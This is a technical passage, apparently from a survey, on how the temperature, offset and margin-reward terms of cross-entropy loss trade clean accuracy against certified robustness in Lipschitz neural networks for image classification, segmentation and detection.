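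When every example is correct and t is small, the average loss behaves like the average of exp(−M/t), so the smallest margins dominate it. The exact minimizer would therefore make the smallest margin as large as the data allow. Training may stop well before that, because at t = 1/10 an example with a margin of 0.5 has a weight of only 0.007. Margins can then stay smaller than the Lipschitz constraint allows.

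Béthune and colleagues show that the signed distance function of the most accurate boundary gives the largest certificates among all classifiers with the same accuracy. This function gives each point's distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, so the certified radius equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Nobody can construct the function directly, because the most accurate boundary is unknown.

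Lowering the temperature can reduce training errors without reducing errors on new images. If some training labels are wrong, the network bends its boundary around those examples too. Béthune and colleagues warn that lowering the temperature far enough may lead to overfitting, just as raising the Lipschitz constant may. They trained one architecture on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The lower the temperature, the more images the network needed before its training and validation accuracy came close together. At high temperatures the two accuracies were close but levelled off at a lower value.

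Standard theoretical bounds also allow more overfitting at lower temperatures. Chiron and colleagues cite bounds on the capacity of a class of L-Lipschitz networks, measured by how well its members can fit random labels, that are proportional to L/√N for N training examples. With L = 1/t, halving the temperature t doubles the bound, and offsetting this takes four times as many examples. These bounds are upper limits, so actual overfitting may be smaller. Béthune and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed temperature, the lowest training loss converges to the lowest expected loss on new data as the training set grows.

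Researchers therefore choose a low t when accuracy matters most. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports training a Lipschitz network that assigns a class to every pixel for maximum accuracy "with a high temperature", which fits the convention where the temperature multiplies the logits.

### A rare example among common ones

A problem with three points can be solved exactly at every temperature. A positive example at 0 has 10% of the total weight, and negative examples at −1 and +1 have 45% each. The 1-Lipschitz function f(x) = 1/2 − |x| classifies all three correctly, with a certified radius of 1/2 at each point.

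The problem is symmetric, so we can look for a symmetric solution. Averaging any f(x) with its mirror image f(−x) gives another 1-Lipschitz function, and because the loss is convex, the average loss does not rise. Write a for f(0) and b for the common value f(−1) = f(1). The average loss is

0.1·log(1 + exp(−a/t)) + 0.9·log(1 + exp(b/t)).

Raising a or lowering b reduces the loss, so the best function uses the whole difference that the Lipschitz condition allows. This gives b = a − 1, which leaves only a to find.

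Raising a slightly also raises b by the same amount. This helps the rare example with a total weight of 0.1/(1 + exp(a/t)) and hurts the common ones with a total weight of 0.9/(1 + exp((1 − a)/t)). At the optimum the two are equal:

1 + exp((1 − a)/t) = 9·(1 + exp(a/t)).

The classifier gets the rare example right only if a is positive. At a = 0, the rare example pulls upwards with weight 0.05, and the common examples pull downwards with weight 0.9/(1 + exp(1/t)). The upward pull is stronger only if exp(1/t) > 17, that is, if

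1/t > ln 17 ≈ 2.83,

or t below about 0.353. Substituting q = exp(a/t) turns the equation for the optimum into 9q² + 8q − exp(1/t) = 0, whose positive root gives the values in the table.

| Temperature t | f(0) | f(±1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7.90 | −8.90 | 90% |
| 1 | −1.34 | −2.34 | 90% |
| 1/2 | −0.29 | −1.29 | 90% |
| 1/4 | 0.18 | −0.82 | 100% |
| 1/10 | 0.39 | −0.61 | 100% |

At t = 1 the output is negative everywhere between −1 and +1, so the classifier assigns every example to the same class. This function minimizes the loss at this temperature. Its average loss is 0.24, while the function from the last row, which classifies every example correctly, would have a loss of 0.44. Because changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz constant, a network trained with plain cross-entropy misclassifies the rare example when L = 1 and classifies it correctly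 when L = 3.

The common examples have a certified radius of 2.34 with the constant classifier, learned at t = 1, and 0.61 with the correct classifier, learned at t = 1/10. The correct classifier also gives the rare example a certified radius of 0.39. At a target radius of 0.3, its certified accuracy is therefore 100%, against 90% for the constant classifier. Both reach 90% at a target of 0.5. At a target of 1, the constant classifier still has 90% and the correct one has 0%.

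The outputs at t = 4 are very negative because the classes are imbalanced. Lowering f everywhere raises the margin on 90% of the weight and reduces it on 10%, so maximizing the average margin alone would lower the outputs without limit, and only the curvature of the loss prevents this. The Wasserstein result therefore needs equally common classes.

For the same arrangement with a rare share p and a distance d between neighbours, the condition becomes

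exp(d/t) > 2(1 − p)/p − 1.

The required 1/t depends on the positive example's rarity only through a logarithm. It rises from 2.83 to 5.28 when that example carries 1% of the weight instead of 10%. Distance has a stronger effect, since halving d doubles the required 1/t. With equal weights the right-hand side is 1, and every temperature gives a correct classifier.

Béthune and colleagues obtained a similar result by training a 1-Lipschitz network on a toy problem in which each class consists of a large cluster with 90% of its weight and a small one with 10%. At low t the network fitted the small clusters, and at high t it ignored them as if they were noise. A network should fit a small cluster of genuine but uncommon images and ignore one of mislabelled images, but the training loss at any one temperature does not distinguish between the two.

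## Clean and certified accuracy measured across temperatures

Chiron and colleagues trained one residual network on CIFAR-10 at several fixed Lipschitz constants L, which is equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature t = 1/L. Each of the network's 18 constrained layers has a constant of L^(1/18), so the product of these constants is L. Even at L = 128, each layer can lengthen a vector by at most 31%. The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over three runs of about 2,200 epochs each. The last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

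| L | t | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Certified share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 89 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 79 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 55 |
| 32 | 1/32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 36 |
| 128 | 1/128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

At this radius, the default setting, L = 1, has 15 points lower clean accuracy and 6 points lower certified accuracy than L = 4. The standard deviations across runs are below 0.3 points, so chance does not explain these differences.

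As L increases above 4, clean accuracy rises but certified accuracy falls. For each point of clean accuracy gained, certified accuracy drops by about 2 points between L = 4 and L = 16, and by about 13 points between L = 16 and L = 32.

Certified accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions that are certified. A higher temperature raises this share but lowers clean accuracy, so certified accuracy peaks at an intermediate temperature. Going from L = 4 to L = 1 raises the share from 79% to 89%, which is too little to make up for the lost clean accuracy.

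The gradient weights explain the collapse at L = 128. In the equivalent 1-Lipschitz network, certification at 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20. With ten classes, an example that has just reached this margin has a weight of at most 0.80 at t = 1/4, 0.27 at t = 1/16 and 0.015 at t = 1/32. At t = 1/128, the weight is already down to 0.015 at a margin of 0.05, a quarter of the required margin, so the example's gradient does almost nothing to widen the margin further.

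### The best temperature depends on the radius

Béthune and colleagues ran a similar sweep on CIFAR-10 in 2022, using three radii. They trained a small convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters for 300 epochs without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which helps explain the lower accuracies. Each pair in the table gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under a gradient-based attack of the same size, both in per cent.

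| Temperature t | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 62.8 | 30.8 / 52.5 | 10.0 / 46.2 | 2.0 / 38.8 |
| 1/4 | 62.1 | 42.9 / 56.8 | 25.5 / 50.2 | 13.1 / 44.3 |
| 1/2 | 56.8 | 44.6 / 53.5 | 33.0 / 49.6 | 23.1 / 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 / 48.2 | 36.2 / 43.6 | 29.3 / 40.4 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 / 43.4 | 34.8 / 40.0 | 30.4 / 36.9 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 / 39.5 | 33.5 / 37.3 | 29.7 / 35.1 |

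Certified accuracy is highest at t = 1/2 for the smallest radius, at t = 1 for the middle one and at t = 2 for the largest. Raising t from 1/2 to 2 multiplies clean accuracy by 0.79 but increases the share of correct predictions that are certified. At radius 36/255 this share rises from 78% to 89%, which is too little to offset the drop in clean accuracy, so certified accuracy falls. At 108/255 it rises from 41% to 67%, which more than offsets the drop, so certified accuracy rises.

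Raising the temperature past the value that maximizes certified accuracy at a given radius lowers both clean and certified accuracy. Raising t from 1/2 to 4 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by almost 8 points, so a trade-off exists at that radius only up to t = 1/2. At 108/255 the trade-off extends to t = 2, but raising t from 1 to 2 lowers clean accuracy by six points for only about one point of certified accuracy.

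In this sweep, the default temperature gives the best certified accuracy at 72/255 and is slightly ahead of t = 1/4 at 36/255. In the larger network of Chiron and colleagues, t = 1/4 beat the default by six points at 36/255. The two experiments differ in architecture, augmentation and training length, so it is unclear which of these moved the optimum, but a temperature tuned on one network may be wrong for another.

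For a given network, the temperature at the end of training seems to matter more than the temperatures used earlier. Béthune and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. They trained 12 networks for 200 epochs at a fixed temperature, then gradually doubled or halved it over another 200 epochs. The networks moved along a common trade-off curve between accuracy and average certified radius. One network started at t = 1 and another at t = 1/4, and both finished at t = 1/2. Their validation accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they gave the same answer on 93.5% of the validation images. If their errors were unrelated, two networks with these accuracies would agree on at most about 65% of the images.

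Some of the networks that started at low temperatures, such as one that went from t = 1/8 to t = 1/16, needed more epochs to reach the curve. Widening the network moved the whole curve towards higher accuracy and larger radii.

### Loose certificates and fragile predictions

At t = 4 and radius 36/255, the small CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy is between 37.0% (certified) and 39.5% (under attack). At t = 1/8, the range is 30.8% to 52.5% at the same radius and 2.0% to 38.8% at radius 108/255. A low certified accuracy at a low temperature may therefore reflect a loose certificate as well as fragile predictions.

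A certificate is loose when the margin shrinks more slowly toward the decision boundary than the Lipschitz constant permits. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 0.2x both have their boundary at 0, a distance of 1 from the points −1 and +1. If we know only that each function is 1-Lipschitz, we can certify a radius of 1 at both points for the first function but only 0.2 for the second.

The temperature affects whether training removes this slack. At t = 1, the function 0.2x has a gradient weight of 0.45 on each point, so training keeps making it steeper. At t = 1/32, the weight is 0.002, so training does little to change the function, which already classifies both points correctly. In the high-temperature limit, the function that maximizes the average margin has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere on the data, which favours tight certificates.

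The best temperatures are lower when robustness is measured by attacks rather than certificates. The small network's accuracy under attack is highest at t = 1/4 for the two smaller radii and at t = 1/2 for the largest, whereas its certified accuracy is highest at t = 1/2, 1 and 2 for the three radii in increasing order. Some of the apparent benefit of a higher temperature may therefore come from a tighter proof rather than from predictions that are harder to change. However, attacks can miss the worst perturbation, so accuracy under attack may overstate the robustness of the low-temperature networks.

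Chiron and colleagues used a stronger test, AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They ran it at a radius of 0.5, about three and a half times the radius of their certificates.

| L | Certified accuracy at 0.14 (36/255) | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

At L = 128, AutoAttack fails on almost a third of the test images at radius 0.5, while the certificate covers fewer than 1% at the much smaller radius. An unconstrained ResNet-18 kept only 0.3% accuracy under the same attack, so even this weak constraint made the predictions much more stable. Accuracy under attack is still 19 points higher at L = 4. The fall in certified accuracy is therefore partly due to more fragile predictions, but the attack results suggest that much of it is due to loose certificates.

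Other methods can do better on this test when a proof is unnecessary. Chiron and colleagues also trained an unconstrained network on attacked images (adversarial training). Its accuracy was 87.0% on clean images and 61.9% under AutoAttack, ahead of every network in the table, but it provides no certificate.

### Fewer training images

Béthune and colleagues trained networks on parts of the CIFAR-10 training set and found more overfitting at low temperatures. Their runs gave the following clean accuracy on the validation images, in per cent.

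| Temperature t | 50,000 images | 12,500 images | 2,500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 62.8 | 55.5 | 44.5 | 37.8 |
| 1/4 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 45.1 | 37.6 |
| 1/2 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 45.6 | 38.6 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 50.1 | 43.9 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 33.8 |

Cutting the training set to 2,500 images lowers accuracy by 18 points at t = 1/8 but only 3 points at t = 4. The best temperature for clean accuracy rises from 1/8 with the full set to 1/2 with 2,500 images. For certified accuracy at 36/255, it rises from 1/2 to 2.

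Béthune and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting at low temperatures and underfitting at high ones. Even when trained on all 50,000 images, the network at t = 4 is less accurate than the network at t = 1/8 trained on 2,500.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of overfitting. With batches of 1,000 images and 300 epochs, the full set gives 15,000 training steps and the smallest subset gives 300. The Fashion-MNIST runs suggest that low-temperature networks need longer to converge, so the shorter training may have hurt them more than the others.

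Chiron and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, using a method that adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. With 50,000 images, this gave L = 34.7, a clean accuracy of 86.9% and a certified accuracy of 25.8% at 36/255. With 10,000 images, it gave L = 15.7, a clean accuracy of 77.4% and a certified accuracy of 37.6%. Certified accuracy rose despite the smaller training set because the certified share of correct predictions went from 30% to 49%. With 1,000 images, L fell to 5.2, clean accuracy to 52.5% and certified accuracy to 30.1%. Changing the amount of data and the temperature together can therefore make it look as though less data improves robustness.

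At a well-chosen temperature, more data helps. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. In the older sweep, the final doubling, from 25,000 images to 50,000, raised the best certified accuracy at 36/255 by only 0.6 points, possibly because the network was too small to use the extra images.

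### Segmentation and object detection

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compares two versions of one segmentation network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The Lipschitz version, trained at a low temperature for maximum accuracy, labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, against 94.4% for the unconstrained version. The difference was larger on mean intersection over union, 51.8 against 64.6. This measure divides the overlap between each class's predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, then averages over classes, so small classes count as much as large ones.

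The accurate Lipschitz network's predictions were too fragile to certify at useful radii. For certification, the paper therefore uses networks trained at t = 1/20 on Cityscapes and at t = 1/5 on two datasets of smaller images, one of pets and one of endoscopic images of polyps.

A certificate for a segmented image has to cover all the pixels together, because one perturbation can affect many of them. The calculation starts with the certified radius of each correctly labelled pixel. The logits of different pixels are separate coordinates of the output, so the squared lengths of their changes add up. An attack of size ε can therefore only change the labels of a group of pixels whose squared radii sum to at most ε². Adding the squared radii in order, smallest first, until the next one would push the sum above ε² gives the largest possible number of changed pixels.

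At t = 1/20, the network certifies 81.8% of Cityscapes pixels at radius 0.1 and 77.3% at radius 0.17, and each certificate takes about a tenth of a second. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, certified 83.1% and 84.8% at the same radii but needed about a minute per image. These guarantees cover very small changes. A perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 colour image shifts each value by about 0.014 on a scale of 0 to 255.

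The share of certified pixels can also hide a poor guarantee for a rare class. For people in the street scenes, intersection over union was 47.4 on unmodified images, but the guaranteed value at radius 0.1 was only 3.8. People occupy few pixels, and in the worst case an attacker uses the whole perturbation on them.

The gap between certificates and attacks also appears in segmentation, and on the pet images it widened as the radius grew. One reason is that the certificate calculation allows every change to the output within the Lipschitz limit, including changes that no perturbation of the image can produce. As the radius grows, it allows more of these impossible changes.

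Temperature also controls the balance between accuracy and robustness in object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects and names them. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) trained a Lipschitz detector at several temperatures on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs containing 20 kinds of object. They applied the temperature only to the classification part of the loss, with the balancing factor in front, and left the layers that place the boxes unconstrained. They measured accuracy under attack but did not provide certificates.

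Lower temperatures improved detection on clean images but worsened it under an attack that tries to make objects disappear. The same trade-off appeared under an attack on the positions of the boxes, although the loss for box positions did not include the temperature. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the temperature changes the features learned in the layers shared by classification and box prediction.

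## Offset: asking the true class to win by more

The temperature sets how gradually an example's weight falls as its margin grows. With two classes and no offset, that fall is centred on a margin of zero, where a prediction becomes correct. The offset u moves the centre to a larger margin, so the loss keeps acting on a correct prediction until it has the certificate the designer wants.

### From a radius to an offset

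A correct prediction is certified at radius ε if its margin M is at least √2·L·ε. Subtracting u from the true class's logit turns the margin into M − u, so the true class still wins only if M is larger than u. If we set

u = √2·L·ε,

the network classifies a training example correctly after the subtraction only if it can certify that example at radius ε. Training for accuracy on the shifted logits is then training for certified accuracy at ε. This idea comes from the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the three usual radii require offsets of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, and a radius of 1 requires √2.

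Some offsets set a target margin larger than the data allow. Two images of different classes can both have a certified radius of ε only if they are at least 2ε apart, since otherwise some image between them would need both labels. An offset of √2 sets a target radius of 1, which all training images can reach only if those of different classes are at least 2 apart.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant L during training instead of fixing it, so their offset changed with L. If the target radius ε is so large that most examples miss it, their network can reduce the shortfall √2·L·ε − M by shrinking all its outputs, which lowers both L and M. They note that for an extremely large target the best function is a constant. In a 1-Lipschitz network with a fixed offset u, shrinking the outputs doesn't lower the offset, so an excessive offset has a different effect.

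### Between a hinge and a straight line

With two classes, the general loss becomes

t · log(1 + exp((u − M)/t)).

As t falls towards zero, the exponential becomes very large if M is below u, and the loss tends to u − M. If M is above u, the exponential vanishes and the loss tends to 0. The limit is therefore the hinge loss max(0, u − M). At any temperature, the smooth loss exceeds the hinge by at most t·ln 2, with the largest difference at M = u. At t = 1/4, this maximum is 0.17. Brau and colleagues present the hinge with u = √2·L·ε as a loss in its own right and the cross-entropy version as a smooth form of it.

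The gradient weight is

w(M) = 1 / (1 + exp((M − u)/t)),

which is the curve for u = 0 moved to the right by u. When t is much larger than both u and M, this is approximately 1/2 + (u − M)/(4t). The offset then adds the same small amount, u/(4t), to every example's weight and hardly changes how the examples compare.

| Temperature t | Offset u | M = −0.5 | M = 0.5 | M = √2 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
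| 1/4 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.943 | 0.231 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| 1/4 | √2 | 0.9995 | 0.975 | 0.500 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.413 | 0.378 |
| 4 | √2 | 0.617 | 0.557 | 0.500 | 0.463 |

An offset of √2 reduces the ratio between the first and last weights from 1.40 to 1.33 at t = 4, but from about 2,600 to 11 at t = 1/4.

Prach and Lampert use u = √2 and t = 1/4 as their main setting. They chose the offset to encourage certificates of radius 1 on the training data, and the temperature to keep the gradient close to its maximum for margins below 0.5. The weight is 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, 0.5 at √2 and 0.09 at 2.

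This setting gives misclassified examples very little priority. A margin of 0.6 is enough for all three usual radii, but an example with that margin still has a weight of 0.96, compared with almost 1 for an example misclassified by 0.5. Below a margin of about 1/2, the loss is nearly a straight line, as it is at a very high temperature, so training in that range mostly raises the average margin. This is consistent with the modest clean accuracy of the AOL networks.

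A large offset differs from a high temperature in two ways. With an offset u, the weight falls off once the margin passes u, whereas with no offset and t = 4, it is still 0.38 at a margin of 2. The offset also does not change how the gradient is divided among the wrong classes, so at t = 1/4 the loss still concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class.

If u is far above every margin that the network can reach, all the weights approach 1 and the two-class loss approaches u − M. Training then maximizes the average margin and may reduce the margins of some examples to do so, as at high temperatures.

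The problem with a rare positive example at 0 and common negative ones at −1 and +1 shows that this can happen even when the offset asks for something possible. That classifier has a single output, so the offset for radius ε is simply u = ε. The function f(x) = 1/2 − |x| gives every point a radius of 1/2, so any offset up to 0.5 is attainable. Repeating the earlier calculation with an offset shows that the minimizer classifies the rare example correctly only if

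u < t · ln((exp(1/t) − 9)/8).

At t = 1/4 the limit is 0.435. With u = 0.45, the loss-minimizing function misclassifies the rare example, although another 1-Lipschitz function would certify all three points at 0.45. At t = 1/10 the limit rises to 0.79, which is higher than any value all three points could satisfy together. The offset works as a target radius only when the temperature is low enough for the loss to resemble a hinge.

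### The offset that extra classes add

With more than two classes, cross-entropy contains an offset even at u = 0. Suppose the true class leads each of its K − 1 rivals by the same margin M. The loss is then

t · log(1 + (K − 1)·exp((u − M)/t)) = t · log(1 + exp((u + t·ln(K − 1) − M)/t)).

The right-hand side is the two-class loss with u + t·ln(K − 1) in place of u. At t = 1, the hidden part, t·ln(K − 1), is 2.2 for 10 classes and 4.6 for 100, giving target radii of 1.55 and 3.25. Plain cross-entropy can therefore require a larger margin than the √2 that Prach and Lampert set on purpose. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 reduces the hidden part to 0.55 and 1.15.

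These values are upper limits, because rivals are seldom equal. In general the hidden offset is t times the logarithm of

Σ exp((sⱼ − s_max)/t),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and s_max is the highest wrong logit. If one rival is far ahead of the others, the sum is close to 1 and the hidden offset is close to zero. Take 100 classes, with one close rival and the other 98 wrong classes 0.5 behind it. The hidden offset is 4.1 at t = 1, 0.66 at t = 1/4 and 0.002 at t = 1/16. A low temperature thus makes the loss depend mainly on u and the strongest rival, while at t = 1 the number of classes matters a great deal.

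Settings tuned on one dataset may therefore have a different effect on a dataset with more or fewer classes. Going from 10 classes to 100 at the same u and t can raise the total offset by t·ln 11, or about 2.4t. At t = 1/4 the increase is 0.60, about the margin needed for certification at 108/255. Keeping the total constant would mean reducing an offset of √2 to about 0.81. If the original offset were only 0.4, no positive value of u could compensate for the extra classes, and the temperature would have to be lowered instead. These corrections assume that all the wrong classes score equally, so they are probably too large for real images, where a few similar classes often score well above the other wrong ones.

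Published work generally keeps the settings fixed across datasets. Prach and Lampert used u = √2 and t = 1/4 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the total offset could be as high as 2.56 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.96 on CIFAR-10. Some of the difference between results on the two datasets may come from this change in the loss rather than from the harder task.

### What happened when both settings changed together

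Prach and Lampert tested five pairs of settings on CIFAR-10 with AOL-Small, the smallest of their three models. The third column gives the target radius set by the offset, u/√2, and the remaining columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Offset u | Temperature t | Target radius | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
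| √2/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| √2 | 1/4 | 1 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4√2 | 1 | 4 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16√2 | 4 | 16 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

Clean accuracy falls by almost 32 points from the first row to the last. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rises from 0% to 30.8% and then falls to 28.6%. The last row is worse than the fourth in every column. To meet its offset, images of different classes would have to be 32 apart, but even an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are only 55 apart.

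The accuracy lost in exchange for a larger radius depends on the starting point. From the second row to the third, clean accuracy falls by 7 points, while certified accuracy rises by about 15 points at 108/255 and barely changes at 36/255. The next step lowers clean accuracy by another 10.6 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1 by 8.6 points, but certified accuracy falls at all three smaller radii.

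In every certified column, the best result comes from a target larger than the column's radius. A target of 1/4 is best for 36/255 (0.14), a target of 1 is best for 72/255 and 108/255, and a target of 4 is best for radius 1. The targets tested are a factor of four apart, so the true optimum may be closer to the radius than the best target listed here.

One reason to aim for a larger margin is that margins are usually smaller on new images than on training images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network whose certified accuracy was 93% on the CIFAR-10 training set but 62% on the test set. An offset acts only on the training margins, so some of its effect is lost on the test set.

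The ratio u/t is 4√2, or about 5.66, in every row, so the table can't show whether t or u caused these changes. By the equivalence between temperature and Lipschitz constant, the rows are the same as training networks with L = 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1/4 at t = 1 and a constant offset of 5.66. Each step down the table stretches the weight curve fourfold along the margin axis without changing its shape.

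In the last two rows, the offset is so large that every example with a margin below 2 has a weight of at least 0.97, so most examples have almost equal weight in both rows. However, the higher temperature spreads the pressure more evenly among the wrong classes. At least part of the 11.6-point drop in clean accuracy between these rows therefore probably comes from the higher temperature.

A comparison with the fixed-L networks of Chiron and colleagues, which had no offset, suggests that the offset also matters. At t = 1/16, their network certified 55% of its correct predictions at radius 36/255, while AOL-Small with u = √2/4 certified 81%. The offset may explain only part of this gap, because the architectures and training procedures differ and AOL-Small was 8 points less accurate on clean images. A gap in this direction is consistent with the example weights, which at the margin needed for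 this radius are at most 0.27 without the offset and at least 0.92 with it.

### Experiments that come closer to separating them

The CIFAR-10 sweeps by Béthune et al. and Chiron et al. at u = 0 isolate the effect of the temperature, or its equivalent. There is much less evidence on the effect of the offset alone. Béthune et al. also considered the hinge loss max(0, m − y·f(x)), which is the zero-temperature limit of the offset loss with u = m, so varying m would isolate the effect of the offset, but only in that limit.

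Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, tried four temperatures from 0.25 to 1 and six offsets from 0.5 to 3 on CIFAR-100. They chose t = 0.75 and u = 2 but did not publish the results for the other values. Their loss also contains an annealing factor, so its best settings may not suit ordinary cross-entropy. Because of an oversight in the code, their later experiments with the same family of networks used an offset of 2√2. They found the settings worked well and did not retune them for other architectures and datasets, though they warn that the values may not fit every case.

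Chiron and colleagues compared offsets of 0 and 3 but adjusted L again for each, so both settings changed.

Prach and Lampert's 2024 work includes another test that seems at first to hold the offset fixed. Its loss is

CE( softmax( s/(std(s) + κ) − y ), y ),

where std(s) is the standard deviation of an example's logits and κ is a constant that they varied. The offset is 1, but the loss subtracts it after dividing the logits. Rewriting the expression inside the softmax as

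(s − (std(s) + κ)·y) / (std(s) + κ)

shows that, in the notation used here, u and t are both std(s) + κ. They change together whenever κ changes, and they also vary from one example to the next.

The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at κ = 0, compared with 76.8% and 61.7% at κ = 1/10. With κ = 0, doubling every logit also doubles the standard deviation, so the margins grow but the loss stays the same. When κ is positive, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss if the true class has the highest logit. A 1-Lipschitz network can scale them up only by using more of the slope that the constraint allows.

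In the same work, Prach and Lampert raised the offset from their usual 1/4 to √2 to see whether 1-Lipschitz networks could fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They also removed data augmentation and trained for 3,000 epochs. A fully connected network then certified almost every training image at radius 1, so an offset of √2 is not too large for the training images. Certified accuracy on the test set was much lower. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the offset, because the augmentation changed too, but it shows that a large offset can work in training without producing equally large certificates on new images.

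### Offsets in later work

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, kept t = 1/4 but set u = 2√2·ε with ε = 36/255. This gives an offset of 0.40, twice what the certificate needs at that radius. They followed an earlier comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers in choosing this offset, and selected their learning rates by certified accuracy at 36/255. The 2024 work used a smaller offset, with u = t = 1/4, which is 25% above the requirement for the same radius.

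The table compares these choices with plain cross-entropy. The last two columns add the largest possible hidden offset, t·ln(K − 1), to u.

| Loss settings | u | t | Target radius u/√2 | Total offset, 10 classes | Total offset, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Prach and Lampert (2022) | 1.41 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.56 |
| Prach and Lampert (2023) | 0.40 | 1/4 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
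| Prach and Lampert (2024) | 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Lai and colleagues (2025) | 2.00 | 3/4 | 1.41 | 3.65 | 5.45 |

Prach and Lampert reduced their explicit offset u by a factor of more than five between 2022 and 2024. They kept the temperature t the same, so the total offset for 10 equal rivals fell only from 1.96 to 0.80. More than two thirds of the 2024 total comes from the number of classes, so reducing u further would change little unless t fell too.

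All these offsets are the same for every example and every rival. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative called EMMA, in which the offset depends on the current runner-up class, so the loss requires the full margin against the closest rival.

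## Certificate regularization and logit annealing: rewarding or damping the margin

Temperature and offset stretch and shift one curve, on which an example's weight always falls as its margin grows. Two later losses change the curve's shape. Certificate regularization adds a constant to the weight of every correctly classified example, however large its margin. Logit annealing instead reduces the weight of examples whose margin is already large.

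### A reward for the certified radius

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, subtract a multiple of the certified radius from plain cross-entropy:

loss = CE( softmax(s), y ) − γ · max(0, M/√2).

The coefficient γ sets the size of the reward. On a correct example, the new term pushes the true logit up and the highest other logit down, each with strength γ/√2, and leaves the remaining logits alone. At γ = 0.5 that strength is 0.354. On a misclassified example the term is zero and has no gradient. With two classes, the gradient weight is therefore

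w(M) = 1/(1 + exp(M)) for M < 0, and 1/(1 + exp(M)) + γ/√2 for M > 0.

At γ = 0.5 it jumps from 0.50 to 0.85 as an example crosses to the correct side.

Singla and colleagues first tried the reward without the maximum, which penalized misclassified examples in proportion to their negative margin. They found that this penalty was too heavy and left the certificates of correctly classified examples small. Without the maximum, the extra term is the average margin multiplied by a constant, which is what cross-entropy approaches at a very high temperature or with a very large offset. The maximum restricts this linear term to correctly classified examples.

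### When the reward has a limit

In an unconstrained network this loss has no lower bound. If the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by c multiplies every margin by c, so as c grows the cross-entropy tends to zero while the reward grows in proportion to c. The gradient of plain cross-entropy with respect to c also tends to zero, but the reward adds a constant term that keeps driving the weights up.

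A 1-Lipschitz network cannot rescale its logits in this way. If it correctly classifies two images of different classes that are a distance d apart, their certified radii add up to at most d. The reward is therefore bounded if the network correctly classifies at least one image from each of two classes.

The margin reward can be exploited in one case, when all the correct predictions belong to a single class. A growing bias towards that class then raises their margins without changing the Lipschitz constant. Each unit of bias lowers the loss by γ/√2 on every example of that class and adds about 1 to the cross-entropy on every other example. If the class makes up a share q of the data, the loss falls without bound when q·γ/√2 exceeds 1 − q. With ten equally common classes this would take a γ of almost 13, so it does not affect the usual benchmarks. At γ = 0.5 it would take one class making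 up more than 74% of the data.

In the earlier problem with one rare positive example and two common negative ones, the common examples carry 90% of the weight. The classifier has a single output f, so the reward is γ times f. For any γ above 0.11, the loss has no minimum because the network can keep lowering f everywhere, regardless of the rare example.

### Does cross-entropy stop raising margins?

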